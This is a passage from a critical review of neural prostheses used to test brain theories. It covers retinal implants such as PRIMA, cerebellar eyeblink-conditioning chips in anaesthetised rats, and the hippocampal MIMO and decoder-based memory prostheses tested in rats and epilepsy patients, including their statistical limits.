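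The experiment therefore supports a fairly strong claim about the signals mouse ganglion cells send to the brain, but almost none about how the retina computes them. Even as an input-output model, the encoder is incomplete. A real retina adjusts itself between night and day, but the researchers had to fit separate encoder parameters for each. The encoder can also be less noisy than the cells it imitates, and so carry more information. That would presumably benefit a patient, but it departs from the original circuit. The hippocampal prosthesis uses the same input-output strategy in a region whose code is much less well understood.

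### Why a cruder substitute works in the ear

The cochlear implant is a much less faithful substitute, but it has been far more successful. It splits sound into frequency bands and uses the strength of each band to set the stimulation at one place along the cochlea, the spiral organ of the inner ear. Many users understand speech even though implants have at most a couple of dozen electrodes and a healthy cochlea has thousands of sensory cells.

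Chirimuuta attributes this to the brain's ability to adapt. The implant supplies far fewer frequency channels than the ear, so the auditory cortex has to adapt before it can recover intelligible speech. People born deaf do best if they receive the implant before the age of two, when the brain is most plastic. This adaptation is also a reason for caution in drawing conclusions about the normal brain from a working implant.

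Golden and colleagues (2019) describe the visual system's ability to adapt to the unnatural input from a crude implant as poorly understood. The layout of the two organs probably explains some of the difference between vision and hearing. Neighbouring fibres in the cochlea carry similar frequencies, so an electrode that excites a whole group of them sends a roughly coherent signal. In the retina, neighbouring ganglion cells can carry opposite signals, and the brain may find it much harder to adapt to an electrode that excites them together.

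### Letting the surviving retina do the work

Another way to supply the missing computation is to stimulate the retina at an earlier stage and let the remaining cells perform it. *Enhanced restoration of visual code after targeting ON bipolar cells* (Rodgers et al., 2025) reports that making ON bipolar cells light-sensitive restored the visual code better than doing the same to ganglion cells. However, bipolar cells are more likely than ganglion cells to die or change after the photoreceptors are lost.

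PRIMA, the most advanced retinal implant for people, takes this approach using electrical stimulation. It replaces the photoreceptors in the damaged centre of the retina. A camera on a pair of glasses captures the scene, and a projector sends it as near-infrared light to a chip beneath the retina. The chip is 2 millimetres square and has 378 pixels, each of which turns the light into electrical pulses that stimulate mainly bipolar cells.

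*Vision Restoration with the PRIMA System in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* (Holz, Le Mer and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in 38 people with advanced macular degeneration. Of the 32 who could be tested after a year, 26 (81%) could read at least 10 more letters on an eye chart, and the average gain was 25.5 letters. Twenty-seven used the device at home to read letters, numbers or words. Nineteen participants had a total of 26 serious adverse events, mostly soon after surgery, and a quality-of-life questionnaire showed no clear change. The trial had no control group, and the manufacturer, Science Corporation, designed it and analysed the data. But participants' vision without the device's glasses was no better than before, so practice with eye charts is unlikely to explain the gain.

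Some of the gain came from the zoom on the glasses. Without zoom or image processing, average acuity was 20/417, almost exactly the limit set by the size of the pixels. With them, participants could read print as small as 20/42. Ordinary magnifying aids typically improve acuity by about 12 letters, roughly half of PRIMA's average gain, so magnification probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

PRIMA is a weaker substitution test than its medical success might suggest. The chip converts light into electrical signals, which is probably the easiest part of the retina's job to copy, and relies on living tissue for much of the rest. It contains no model of what horizontal, bipolar and amacrine cells compute. If a patient reads a word with it, that is good evidence that the surviving circuit still works, but not that anyone understands how it works.

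PRIMA received European approval in July 2026, and Science Corporation said that the first commercial implants would probably take place in Germany (*Science Corp. Announces European Commercial Launch of PRIMA*, 2026). In October the company announced that the benefits had lasted for three years. The device was still awaiting US clearance that month (*Media Monitor*, 2026), and in November *Science Corp raises $400m for its PRIMA vision implant* (Stan, 2026) reported new funding for a US launch.

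An older implant, the Argus II, sits on the inner surface of the retina and mainly stimulates ganglion cells. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Advances in neuroprostheses* that it has 60 electrodes and a best recorded acuity of 20/1262. They find that recent work on retinal implants has mainly aimed for finer and wider stimulation (one new array has 2,215 sites) and safer, less invasive hardware. Neither aim involves a better model of the retina's code, which is roughly what Nirenberg and Pandarinath complained about in 2012.

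Some researchers are still working on the code. *Image modifications reduce differences in natural-image encoding by retinal ganglion cells* (Ramakrishna and Gollisch, 2026) reports that altering images before showing them to optogenetically treated retinas brought the ganglion cells' responses closer to natural ones. For touch, there is already evidence from people that a better code helps. He, Chen and colleagues describe an experiment that used a model of how touch fibres fire to stimulate the remaining nerves of an amputated arm. In a test of telling soft objects from hard ones, reactions were 56% faster than with stimulation proportional to the sensor's reading.

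## A computer model in place of the rat cerebellum

The parameters of Nirenberg and Pandarinath's retinal encoder stay fixed after fitting. A fixed model would be a poor substitute for the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, because much of the cerebellum's job is to learn the timing of movements. In 2014 and 2015, two overlapping groups connected models of one small cerebellar circuit to anaesthetised rats. The rats then began to show a learned reflex that their own brains could not have acquired under the anaesthetic.

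### Learning to blink before the puff

In eyeblink conditioning, an animal hears a tone and, a fraction of a second later, feels a puff of air on its eye. At first it blinks only at the puff, but after many pairings it starts to close its eye shortly before the puff is due. If the experimenter then keeps playing the tone without the puff, the learned blink disappears, an effect called extinction. If the pairings resume, the animal relearns the blink faster than it first learned it, which is called savings.

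Ablation experiments point clearly to the cerebellum. *A Longer Interstimulus Interval Yields Better Learning in Adults and Young Adolescents* cites work showing that animals can still learn the blink without a forebrain, but that removing only the cerebellum abolishes it.

Signals about the tone and the puff reach the cerebellum by separate routes. Tone signals pass through the pontine nuclei in the brainstem, and then through many parallel fibres, to large neurons called Purkinje cells. Puff signals reach the same cells from the inferior olive, another brainstem structure. Purkinje cells normally inhibit the deep nuclei, which provide the cerebellum's output. When the Purkinje cells pause, the deep nuclei become active and, through a relay, excite the facial nucleus, whose motor neurons close the eyelid. To time the blink, the Purkinje cells therefore have to learn when to pause.

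The classical theory of how they do this goes back to David Marr, James Albus and Masao Ito. In the version that both groups used, a parallel-fibre synapse weakens if it is active at about the same time as a signal from the olive, and strengthens if it is active alone. As the synapses weaken, the tone excites the Purkinje cell less, so the pause begins sooner and the blink comes earlier.

The deep nuclei also inhibit the olive, and this should keep the blink from moving earlier and earlier. Once the blink is early enough, the inhibition stops the puff signal from reaching the Purkinje cell. The synapses then strengthen slightly and the blink moves later, until the puff signal gets through again.

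### A theory with one adjustable number

Herreros, Giovannucci and colleagues (2014), in *A Cerebellar Neuroprosthetic System*, turned this theory into a short program. When the program detects the tone, it starts a trace that represents the Purkinje cell's activity and falls from 1 to 0.5 over 350 milliseconds. It multiplies the trace by a weight, w, which represents the strength of the synapses, and triggers a blink if the result drops below 0.2. If the trace falls in a straight line, the blink comes

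t = 700 × (1 − 0.2 ÷ w)

milliseconds after the program detects the tone. The weight starts at 0.5, which gives 420 milliseconds. The trace has ended by then, so there is no blink. At a weight of 0.4 the blink comes at 350 milliseconds, the last possible moment, and at 0.25 it comes at 140. Everything the program learns is stored in w.

The weight falls whenever the olive signals between 100 and 400 milliseconds after the tone, and rises if it doesn't. The researchers chose the sizes of the two steps so that, as closely as possible, the program would learn within tens of pairings, unlearn within tens of tones without puffs, and otherwise keep the weight from drifting. Preventing drift is hard because the olive signals about once a second even without a puff. At that rate, a stray signal falls into roughly three in ten of the 300-millisecond windows, and the upward steps have to cancel the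 resulting decreases.

Herreros and colleagues first tested the program on simulated signals. They then used recordings of 30 pairings and two minutes of background activity from the rat itself to set the step sizes and detection thresholds for the live experiment. These recordings contained no learned blinks for the program to copy.

### One rat, 370 trials

The live experiment used one rat. Electrodes in its pontine nuclei and inferior olive sent signals to the program, and an electrode in its facial nucleus closed the eye whenever the program triggered a blink. The "tone" was a burst of white noise that began 300 milliseconds before the puff.

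Herreros and colleagues gave the rat 190 pairings. The first blink came on trial 29, but it was too late to anticipate the puff. The first well-timed blink came on trial 118, and well-timed blinks appeared regularly toward the end of the pairings. The weight averaged 0.25 on those trials, and the blinks began about 50 milliseconds before the puff. The researchers then presented the noise alone 180 times. The rat made only four more well-timed blinks, the last on the 30th of these trials, but late blinks took about 100 trials to disappear.

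The rat acquired the blink and lost it again. The paper also claims retention, but extinction began straight after the pairings, with no delay to test whether the memory lasted. The only evidence for retention is that w kept its value between trials, which were 10 to 15 seconds apart.

The olive's background activity rose during the pairings and fell during extinction, and either change would have pushed w in the direction that learning predicts. To measure this effect, the researchers ran 20,000 simulations in which they shuffled the timing of the olive signals within each trial, so that the puff no longer reliably followed the noise. The weight still fell and the program produced a few blinks, though clearly fewer than in the real experiment. These background changes therefore probably account for only part of the result. A revised program that readjusted its step sizes every 150 seconds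 learned nothing from the shuffled signals, but the researchers tested it only on recorded data.

A second problem limits what the experiment can show about the theory. Each stimulation of the facial nucleus interfered with the olive recording, so the equipment blanked out that recording for two seconds after every blink. The program's own inhibition of the olive therefore had nothing to block. The paper presents its results as evidence that this inhibition stabilises the learned blink, but in the live rat the blanking stabilised it. The evidence for the inhibition, and for the 100-millisecond delay the researchers built into it, comes from their simulations.

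### Three rats and a chip

In *A neuro-inspired model-based closed-loop neuroprosthesis*, Hogri, Bamford and colleagues (2015) put a similar model on a small, low-power chip and connected it to three rats. The chip filtered the raw recordings, detected the noise and the puff, adjusted a single artificial synapse and triggered the blink, all in real time. In one rat (number 15), the researchers recorded the puff signal from the trigeminal nucleus, which the signal reaches before the olive and where it was easier to detect.

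| | Rat 15 | Rat 20 | Rat 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairings | 145 | 145 | 60 |
| Trial of first blink | 53 | 56 | 17 |
| Blink rate, last third of pairings | 45.2% | 22.5% | 50% |
| Average start of blink after noise | 313 ms | 342 ms | 169 ms |
| Puffs detected | 93% | 29% | 43% |
| False puff detections per second | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.96 |
| Blink rate, last third of extinction | 0% | 0% | 10% |

Healthy rats don't blink on every trial either, so the rates are less disappointing than they look. The timing is a bigger problem. The puff came at 300 milliseconds, so in rats 15 and 20 the average blink began slightly too late to protect the eye. A healthy animal starts to blink 100 to 200 milliseconds before the puff. Hogri and colleagues had expected late blinks because their chip had no delay in its equivalent of the inhibition of the olive, and Herreros and colleagues had found in simulations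 that without this delay the blinks come too late to be useful.

The errors in the other results are also consistent with the learning rule. The chip missed most of the puffs in rat 20, which learned least. In rat 21 it detected puffs that had not happened, so the synapse weakened too much, the blinks came too early, and extinction was incomplete.

The rats' own brains probably did not do the learning, because animals do not show learned blinks under this kind of anaesthesia. Hogri and colleagues also never saw their rats blink, even at the puff, unless the chip stimulated them. They could not exclude changes in the rats' tissue that altered the signals reaching the chip, but they found no systematic change in detection quality during training. The anaesthesia is a cleaner way to disable the original circuit than a partial lesion.

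### Replacing a response and replacing the capacity to learn

Suppose researchers fit an input-output model to a rat that has already learned to blink 250 milliseconds after a tone, when a puff of air reaches its eye. The model may reproduce that blink perfectly, but it will keep producing it at 250 milliseconds even if the puffs stop or move to 400 milliseconds. It replaces one response the cerebellum learned without replacing the cerebellum's ability to learn others.

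Hogri and colleagues draw this contrast with earlier prostheses, including one for the hippocampus built on a fitted MIMO (multi-input, multi-output) model. They compare the two kinds of device to two kinds of amnesia. An animal with a fitted model keeps old habits but cannot form new ones, while an animal with their chip can form new habits but has lost whatever the damaged tissue had learned. The difference matters medically because a fitted model needs recordings from the circuit while it still works, and few patients will have had their cerebellum recorded before it was damaged.

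Replacing the capacity to learn is a harder test of a theory than using a fitted model, which only has to produce responses like those in its training data. The rats in these experiments had no learned blinks to record, so the program and the chip had to learn to produce them by applying the proposed rule to signals from the pontine nuclei and the olive. If those signals had been too noisy to teach the timing of a blink, the replacements would have failed with any choice of step sizes.

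However, the researchers chose step sizes that would make the models learn from pairings and unlearn from the noise alone, so some of the success was built in. Because both live experiments used only a 300-millisecond interval, neither showed that the timing would adapt to a different one.

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2018) describe a more detailed substitute in *Real-time cerebellar neuroprosthetic system*. They simulated the circuit with spiking neurons on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a reconfigurable chip, and connected it to anaesthetised rats. *Study on Microcircuitry of the Cerebellum and Its Computation for Delay Eyeblink Conditioning*, a 2019 doctoral thesis at City University of Hong Kong that covers the same system, reports that the model had about 10,000 neurons and learned the blink at several intervals. It also reports that the simulated neurons' firing patterns and the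 pattern of the blinks were physiologically realistic. The match in firing patterns is useful extra evidence because Herreros's program has no individual neurons to compare with real ones.

### Other theories that might have passed

Anaesthetising the rats kept the experiments clean, but it also made the chip's task easier. In an awake rat, the pontine nuclei are more active and less synchronised, so their response to the noise would be harder to detect. The olive also responds to the animal's own movements, and the chip could misclassify those responses as puffs. Because the rats were unconscious, the experiments could not show whether a substitute would work alongside everything else the cerebellum does.

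The researchers had also solved part of the problem in advance by moving their electrodes until they found reliable responses to the noise and the puff, then setting thresholds that turned these responses into simple events. A real Purkinje cell receives signals from a vast number of parallel fibres, and the animal has to learn which of them predict the puff. A harder test would have added a second sound that was never followed by a puff, to see whether the rat would blink only at the first. Every blink was also produced by the same 150-millisecond burst of stimulation, so the models controlled whether and when the rat blinked, but not how far or how fast the eyelid closed.

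Even on this task, the program's success is consistent with theories other than the classical one. Herreros and colleagues say that w could represent weakening at the parallel-fibre synapses "and/or other kinds of associative plasticity". An engineer who had never heard of Purkinje cells could have written much the same program as a timer that moves the blink earlier after a puff and later when no puff comes. Antonietti, Casellato and colleagues (2017), in *Model-Driven Analysis of Eyeblink Classical Conditioning*, reproduced eyeblink conditioning with a simulated cerebellum that learns at three sites instead of one. The program also assumes a falling trace that indicates how long ago the tone began, which does not explain how the cerebellum keeps track of that time. According to *A Biologically Plausible Spiking Neural Model of Eyeblink Conditioning in the Cerebellum*, it is still unclear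 how the cerebellum learns such precise timing.

The Hong Kong thesis found a connection, missing from the 2014 and 2015 models, that runs from one of the deep nuclei back to the pontine nuclei and strengthens the tone signal on its way to the cerebellum. Inhibiting this connection slowed the animals' learning, and exciting it sped learning up. A substitute could evidently pass the basic test without this connection. Recordings have also complicated the classical theory, in which fibres from the olive signal only errors, by showing that these fibres respond to rewards and to cues that predict them.

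The two groups interpret their results differently, although several researchers worked on both projects. According to the 2014 paper, the prosthesis "directly validates a theory of cerebellar learning". Hogri and colleagues draw the better-supported conclusion that their findings prove only that the model can perform the function in a living animal, not that it accurately mimics the biological mechanism.

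One way to tell the theories apart would be to test for savings, the faster relearning seen in real animals after extinction. In rats 15 and 20, the artificial synapse returned to its original strength during extinction. That synapse was the chip's only memory, so a second round of pairings should have taken about as long as the first. Neither group retrained its rats to check. Another option is to damage the model, as Geminiani, Casellato and colleagues (2018) did in *A Multiple-Plasticity Spiking Neural Network*. They damaged a simulated cerebellum in three ways and compared its learning deficits with those of patients and animals.

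## The hippocampal memory prosthesis

Hogri and colleagues contrasted their cerebellar chip with a hippocampal prosthesis that uses a fitted model instead of a learning rule. Theodore Berger and Dong Song at the University of Southern California built the prosthesis with Sam Deadwyler and Robert Hampson at Wake Forest. They tested it first in rats and later in people with epilepsy, and memory improved in several experiments. It is less clear how much of the hippocampus the device replaced, and a simpler method based on a decoder may work about as well.

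### From CA3 to CA1

The hippocampus turns short-term memories of events into long-term ones, and damage to it can permanently remove that ability. Signals arrive from the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, pass through three regions in turn (the dentate gyrus, CA3 and CA1) and leave through a fourth, the subiculum. According to He, Chen and colleagues, the dense connections between CA3's neurons let it link the parts of an experience and complete a memory from a fragment. CA1 combines CA3's output with direct input from the entorhinal cortex and passes the result on.

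The prosthesis is meant to bridge a break between CA3 and CA1. It records spikes in CA3, computes the spikes that CA1 should produce, and stimulates CA1 in that pattern. It therefore replaces the step from CA3 to CA1, and CA1's own cells still have to carry the output. In *Extraction and restoration of hippocampal spatial memories with non-linear dynamical modeling*, Song, Harway and colleagues (2014) admit that the nature of this step is still largely unclear, and they copy it from recordings without first working out what it does.

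### The MIMO model

The multi-input, multi-output (MIMO) model predicts the spikes of many CA1 neurons from the spikes of many CA3 neurons, with a separate model for each CA1 neuron. In the version that Song and colleagues describe, time runs in steps of 2 milliseconds, and at each step the model computes

w = u(k, x) + a(h, y) + ε

If w reaches a threshold, θ, the model neuron spikes and its output y is 1. Otherwise y is 0.

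The first term, u, is the combined effect of the recorded CA3 spikes, x. The second, a, is the after-effect of the model neuron's own recent spikes, since a real neuron is usually harder to excite just after it has fired. The third, ε, is random noise, representing everything that makes a neuron respond differently to the same input. It has to account for many missing inputs, because the electrodes pick up only a few dozen CA3 cells and the model has no input from the entorhinal cortex.

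The letters k and h stand for Volterra kernels, named after the mathematician Vito Volterra. A kernel is a table of weights that specifies how much a past event matters now, depending on how long ago it happened. Written out, the first term is

u(t) = k₀ + Σ k₁(τ) x(t − τ) + Σ k₂(τ₁, τ₂) x(t − τ₁) x(t − τ₂)

with the sums taken over every CA3 neuron and over the last two seconds. The constant k₀ is the value of u when no input arrives. The first-order kernel, k₁, gives the effect of a single spike that arrived τ ago, much as the filter in Nirenberg and Pandarinath's retinal encoder weights recent light. The second-order kernel, k₂, gives the extra effect of two spikes from the same neuron, beyond what each would have had alone. The after-effect has only a first-order kernel:

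a(t) = Σ h(τ) y(t − τ)

Suppose that θ is 1, k₀ is zero and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. Two spikes arrive from one CA3 neuron 10 milliseconds apart. Each adds 0.3, and k₂ adds another 0.2 for the pair, so u is 0.8. The output neuron then spikes if the noise is at least 0.2, which happens about 16% of the time. Without the pair term, the noise would have to be at least 0.4, and the chance of a spike would be about 2%. The chance would also be about 2% with the pair term if the output neuron had just fired and its after-effect were −0.2.

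Fitting these kernels directly would be impractical. Two seconds contain 1,000 steps, so k₁ would need 1,000 weights for each CA3 neuron, and k₂ about half a million. Song and colleagues instead build each kernel from a few smooth, decaying curves called Laguerre functions. With three curves, k₁ would need three coefficients and k₂ six. The fitting procedure also penalises every group of coefficients it keeps, so CA3 neurons that do not help to predict a given CA1 neuron drop out of its model.

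The kernels capture timing and some of the nonlinear ways in which inputs combine, but they do not identify causes. A pair of spikes might have an extra effect because the synapse releases more transmitter the second time, or because the first spike quietened a nearby inhibitory cell, and k₂ would be the same in either case. The variables u and a are named after a neuron's synaptic potential and after-potential, but the model only relates inputs to outputs. The 2014 version also leaves out second-order effects between different CA3 neurons, so no kernel represents any extra effect of two cells firing together.

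Song and colleagues then asked whether the predicted CA1 spikes still contained the memory. They used recordings from two rats that had to remember whether a lever had appeared on the left or the right. The researchers trained a decoder, a form of logistic regression, to tell left from right:

P(left) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−w₀ − Σ F(t) x(t)))

Here w₀ is a constant, x(t) marks the spikes of each neuron in the two seconds before and after the lever press, and F(t) is a weight for each neuron at each moment, positive where a spike is evidence for "left". The decoder identified the lever from CA3 spikes on 100% of new trials in both rats. It was right on 100% of trials in one rat and 91.3% in the other when given real CA1 spikes, and on 91% and 87.5% when given the CA1 spikes that the MIMO model predicted.

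CA3 spikes identified the lever perfectly, so a model that copied its input could have preserved that information. But Song and colleagues decoded the predicted CA1 spikes with the same weights they used for real ones. The model had therefore put the information into roughly the form that CA1 uses. It used one set of coefficients for both levers and received no separate signal indicating which lever the rat had pressed.

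### Rats, levers and strong codes

In *A cortical neural prosthesis for restoring and enhancing memory* (2011), Berger, Hampson and colleagues tested the prosthesis in rats. Each trial began with a single lever, on the left or the right, which the rat pressed. The lever then retracted, and the rat had to poke its nose into a device on the opposite wall until a delay ended. Then both levers appeared, and the rat earned a little water by pressing the one it had not already pressed. Rats do worse at this task as the delay gets longer.

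The researchers first used the model only to predict. As the rat pressed the first lever, the model computed a CA1 pattern from the live CA3 spikes. The researchers called patterns typical of correct trials strong codes and patterns typical of errors weak codes. When the equipment detected a strong code, it made the trial harder by extending the delay to as long as 60 seconds. *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus* (Deadwyler, Berger and colleagues, 2013) reports that 15 rats did better on these trials than on equally long trials that the model had not selected. The advantage disappeared when the researchers scrambled the model's coefficients. So the model's output at the first lever predicted whether the rat was likely to remember. The model may have been partly detecting how closely the rat was paying attention.

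Next, the researchers turned strong codes into electrical pulses and delivered them through the CA1 electrodes about 50 milliseconds after the corresponding activity in CA3. Nine trained rats chose the correct lever more often on trials with stimulation than on trials without it. In control tests, the same pulses delivered three seconds late made no significant difference, so the extra current alone was not enough. Neither scrambled nor reversed patterns reproduced the benefit, and scrambled patterns sometimes made the rats perform worse.

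However, the hippocampus in these rats was working normally, so the stimulation was added to CA1's own activity. The improvement also shows that the device was not a faithful substitute for the circuit, since a faithful substitute would turn weak CA3 activity into a weak CA1 pattern, and the rat would forget as often as before. Deadwyler and colleagues explain that they could raise performance above normal by delivering a strong code on trials when CA3 had not produced the input for one.

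The stimulation also seems to have changed the rats. Five of them received it on 25 to 30 trials per session for 15 sessions. Their scores rose steadily, even on unstimulated trials, where they exceeded those of 20 equally trained rats that had never been stimulated. This would benefit a patient, but it complicates the experiment as a substitution test, because the rest of the system had changed by the end.

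### When the researchers blocked the circuit

Berger and colleagues came closest to a replacement in a further experiment on five rats. They used a drug to block synaptic transmission in the hippocampus, which impaired the rats' memory. Stimulation partly restored it.

In this experiment the device delivered a stored pattern that had already proved effective in the same rat, rather than computing one from CA3 activity. This may have been unavoidable, since a model needs reasonably normal input and the drug disrupts hippocampal firing. But it meant that the rat's CA3 activity on a given trial no longer determined what reached CA1.

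No rat therefore underwent a full substitution test, in which the model runs live while the original circuit is impaired. The model ran live only in the undrugged rats, whose original circuit was still working, and not in the drugged rats, whose circuit was impaired. The drug experiment is good evidence that a pattern derived with the model can partly compensate for damage to the hippocampus. It does not show that the model can convert a given trial's CA3 activity into the right CA1 activity when the living connection cannot, as a prosthesis would have to do continually.

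Berger and colleagues said that it "was not necessary to understand" what the firing encoded in order to build the device. The results in rats support this engineering claim. The researchers needed to know which firing patterns went with success, and they learned this from the recordings. The philosophers Carl Craver and Mazviita Chirimuuta have drawn different conclusions about what prostheses can reveal about the brain.

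### One rat's pattern in another rat's brain

In their 2013 experiment, Deadwyler and colleagues sent the output of one rat's model to another rat. The donor was well trained. The recipient had learned to press a lever, poke its nose and press the opposite lever, but had never faced a delay longer than the one to three seconds this sequence took. The rats worked at the same time in separate chambers, and both got the same first lever on each trial.

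When the donor's CA3 activity produced a strong code, the equipment sent the corresponding pulses to the recipient's CA1 electrodes rather than to the donor's. The recipient then had to wait 8, 12 or 16 seconds before choosing. Recipients did better on these trials than on trials with the same delays but no stimulation.

Deadwyler and colleagues call this a transfer of memory, which slightly overstates the result. The recipient already knew the rule and had just pressed the same lever, so the donor's pattern may have strengthened a memory that the recipient was already forming.

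The pattern's success is still surprising, because the two sets of electrodes cannot have touched matching cells. A pattern that depended on exactly which neurons fired should have been useless in another brain. Trained rats' hippocampi may share a coarser layout that electrodes 200 micrometres apart can target, or the pulses may have improved the recipient's encoding generally. A comparison with unstimulated trials cannot distinguish between these explanations, but sending the recipient the donor's pattern for the wrong lever could.

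### The first human patients

Some people with severe epilepsy have electrodes implanted in the brain for a week or two so that doctors can find where their seizures start. The team recruited such patients, recorded from their hippocampus on one day and stimulated it on a later one, so the model had to be ready in between. In *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, a review of memory prostheses, Mo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write that fully fitting the model takes hundreds of hours on one workstation. By dividing the work among many computers, the team cut this to the 72 hours that the hospital schedule allowed.

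Hampson, Song and colleagues (2018) reported the first results in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*. Patients saw an image, waited through a short delay and picked it out from several others. Stimulation while they were looking at the image improved their performance by 37%. In a second test, patients had to recognise photographs they had seen up to 75 minutes earlier, and the improvement was 35%. Random stimulation did not help. The improvements are relative, so a patient who would otherwise get 60% of trials right would get 81% with a 35% improvement.

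The study included eight patients, according to the university press release *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (Beck, 2018). The researchers had not disabled any part of the patients' hippocampus, so the stimulation again added to the living circuit's own activity. In the release, Hampson described the stimulation as a boost to a patient's own memory and "not as a replacement" for it.

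It is less clear whether the model ran live. Beck writes that the researchers worked out a code from the correct trials and played it back to the patient. According to a later paper by the team, the MIMO model computed each trial's pattern during the session from the patient's ongoing activity. Another paper describes a script programmed in advance to emulate the model. The difference matters to the test because playing back a recording shows only that the pattern is useful, while computing it live would also test the model's account of how CA1 responds to CA3.

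Brent Roeder, who worked on the project at Wake Forest, described the team's aim in Physics World's *neural prosthetic aims to boost memory*. He said most brain interfaces leave the brain to figure out what to do with their input, whereas his team tries to match what the brain is already doing. The cochlear implant is an example of the first kind. If the hippocampal patterns match the brain's own, they should work without months of adaptation, and the patients had only a few days.

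### Stimulating with a decoder

The team's second method, the memory decoding model (MDM), was developed from the decoder that distinguished left levers from right ones. It uses a patient's CA3 and CA1 spikes to classify an image as an animal, building, plant, tool or vehicle, without modeling the step from CA3 to CA1. To stimulate, the researchers run this process in reverse. They take the activity that went with a category, remove whatever it shares with the other categories, and turn the rest into a fixed four-second pattern of pulses. Each patient gets five patterns, one per category.

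The MDM computes nothing during the session. A script that already contains the category of every image selects the stimulation pattern, so the stimulation depends on what the experimenters know about the image and not on activity in the patient's CA3. In IEEE EMBS's *Neurostimulation is an increasingly promising type of intervention*, Hampson explained the intended uses by comparing MIMO stimulation to a splint or crutch that a patient might rely on continuously, and the MDM to handing someone their keys.

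*Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory* (Roeder, Riley and colleagues, 2022) compared the two methods in 25 epilepsy patients from the same pool as the 2018 study. The researchers afterwards grouped the patients by medical history into those with a traumatic brain injury, those with repeated milder injuries, and controls with epilepsy but no history of head impact. Patients saw images with or without stimulation and, at least 15 minutes later, rated how familiar each one looked when shown among other images. The table gives the percentage of trials on which they recognised the image.

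| Patients | Method | Number | No stimulation | Matched stimulation | Relative change | Control stimulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No head injury | MIMO | 4 | 66.0% | 89.7% | +36.0% | 67.5% |
| No head injury | MDM | 10 | 70.2% | 79.9% | +13.8% | 71.7% |
| Repeated milder injuries | MIMO | 2 | 52.3% | 65.9% | +26.1% | 12.5% |
| Repeated milder injuries | MDM | 5 | 70.2% | 79.1% | +12.7% | 71.7% |
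| Traumatic brain injury | MIMO | 5 | 73.6% | 80.8% | +9.8% | 59.8% |
| Traumatic brain injury | MDM | 4 | 61.8% | 78.6% | +27.3% | 58.5% |

Recognition rose with matched stimulation in every row, and the effect of stimulation was statistically significant across the whole study. Roeder and colleagues also conclude that MIMO stimulation is more effective than MDM stimulation, but the figures support this conclusion much less strongly.

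MIMO outperformed the MDM most clearly among the controls, but that result comes from four patients. Among patients with traumatic brain injury, the MDM did better, with a relative gain nearly three times as large as MIMO's. Much of this reversal is due to different baselines. The patients who received MDM stimulation scored 12 points lower without stimulation, so they had more room to improve, and both groups reached about 80% with it. Across all groups, weighted by size, the average gain was about 14 percentage points with MIMO and 11 with the MDM, a small difference compared with the variation between patients.

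Roeder and colleagues also write that MIMO produced at least double the benefit of the MDM whether or not a patient's memory was impaired, but their own results for the two groups contradict this. Among patients with normal memory, the relative gains were nearly equal, at 14.5% with MIMO and 13.4% with the MDM. Among those with impaired memory, the gains were 33.2% and 19.3%, a larger difference but still less than double.

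The study's main statistical analysis found no significant effect of model type (p = 0.70). If the two methods were equally good, a difference at least this large would appear about 70% of the time. The analysis also found no significant evidence that the better method depended on the kind of injury, so the reversal after brain injury is no better supported than MIMO's overall lead. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

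The comparison is weaker still because only four patients tried both methods, so most of it is between different people. The reported group sizes are also inconsistent. The results list 11 patients for MIMO and 19 for the MDM, while the description of the patients gives 13 and 15. The control stimulation differed too. For MIMO it was a random pattern, and for the MDM it was the pattern for a different category, which might share useful features with the right one. MIMO could therefore look better against its own control only because random pulses do more harm than the wrong category's pattern.

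Roeder and colleagues left buildings out of the analysis, which favoured the MDM because its stimulation always reduced recognition of that category. They had some reason to, since "building" had covered everything from houses to bridges and was probably too mixed to have a pattern of its own. Still, a method that fails on one category in five is less useful than its score on the other four suggests. MIMO may well be the better method, but the experiment doesn't show that it is.

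If the two methods do turn out to work about equally well, the prosthesis would be weaker evidence that the MIMO model captures what happens between CA3 and CA1, because patients would benefit about as much from a fixed pattern that doesn't model this process.

### Does the content matter?

If the MDM's patterns represent categories, the animal pattern should help a patient remember a picture of a dog but not a picture of a hammer. The MIMO model makes no such prediction. Roeder, She and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, tested the MDM's prediction in 14 patients, this time with buildings included.

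They analysed each of the 67 combinations of patient and category separately. When the pattern matched the image, recognition improved significantly in nine combinations and worsened significantly in five. When the pattern belonged to another category, recognition improved in seven and worsened in nine. Matched stimulation did better, as expected, but only slightly. When they pooled each patient's trials, matched stimulation significantly improved recognition in three patients and significantly worsened it in four.

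The results look better among the six patients who had impaired memory and received stimulation on both sides of the brain. For them, matched patterns produced nine improvements and two declines, while mismatched patterns produced equal numbers of each. The method may work in such patients, but this was the most favourable of several subgroups, and the study was far too small to confirm it. A patient typically saw only six or seven images per category with matched stimulation, and Roeder and colleagues put the statistical power of each comparison at about 10%. A study with so little power misses most real effects and tends to overestimate those it detects.

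The 2024 results are not independent of the earlier ones, either. Going by the patient codes, 12 of the 14 patients had also taken part in the 2022 study.

Roeder and colleagues attribute this to the patterns being less specific than intended. Pictures of plants and animals share colours and backgrounds, and one patient may look at the penguin in a picture while another looks at the iceberg. The researchers also leave open whether the stimulation writes a code into the hippocampus or reinforces one that is already there.

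A decoder can read categories accurately without giving researchers a good pattern to write into the hippocampus. Mo and colleagues describe more recent work in which the MDM identified image categories from 24 patients' spikes with accuracy well above chance. That study also found that CA3 and CA1 carry largely the same information about category. If this information passes from CA3 to CA1 more or less unchanged, the MIMO model can preserve it without capturing whatever else CA1 does to its input.

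### Slow pulses as an explanation

The rate of stimulation may matter more than its pattern. When other groups stimulated the human hippocampus at high, fixed frequencies, memory usually got worse, by 20–50% in one study that the 2024 paper cites. In an early report on three patients, Roeder, Couture and colleagues predicted that pulses patterned on the patient's own neurons would improve memory instead. But the team's stimulation was also sparse and never exceeded 20 pulses a second on any electrode. Some of the MDM patterns contained bursts at about the rate of theta, a natural hippocampal rhythm of a few cycles a second that is important for forming memories.

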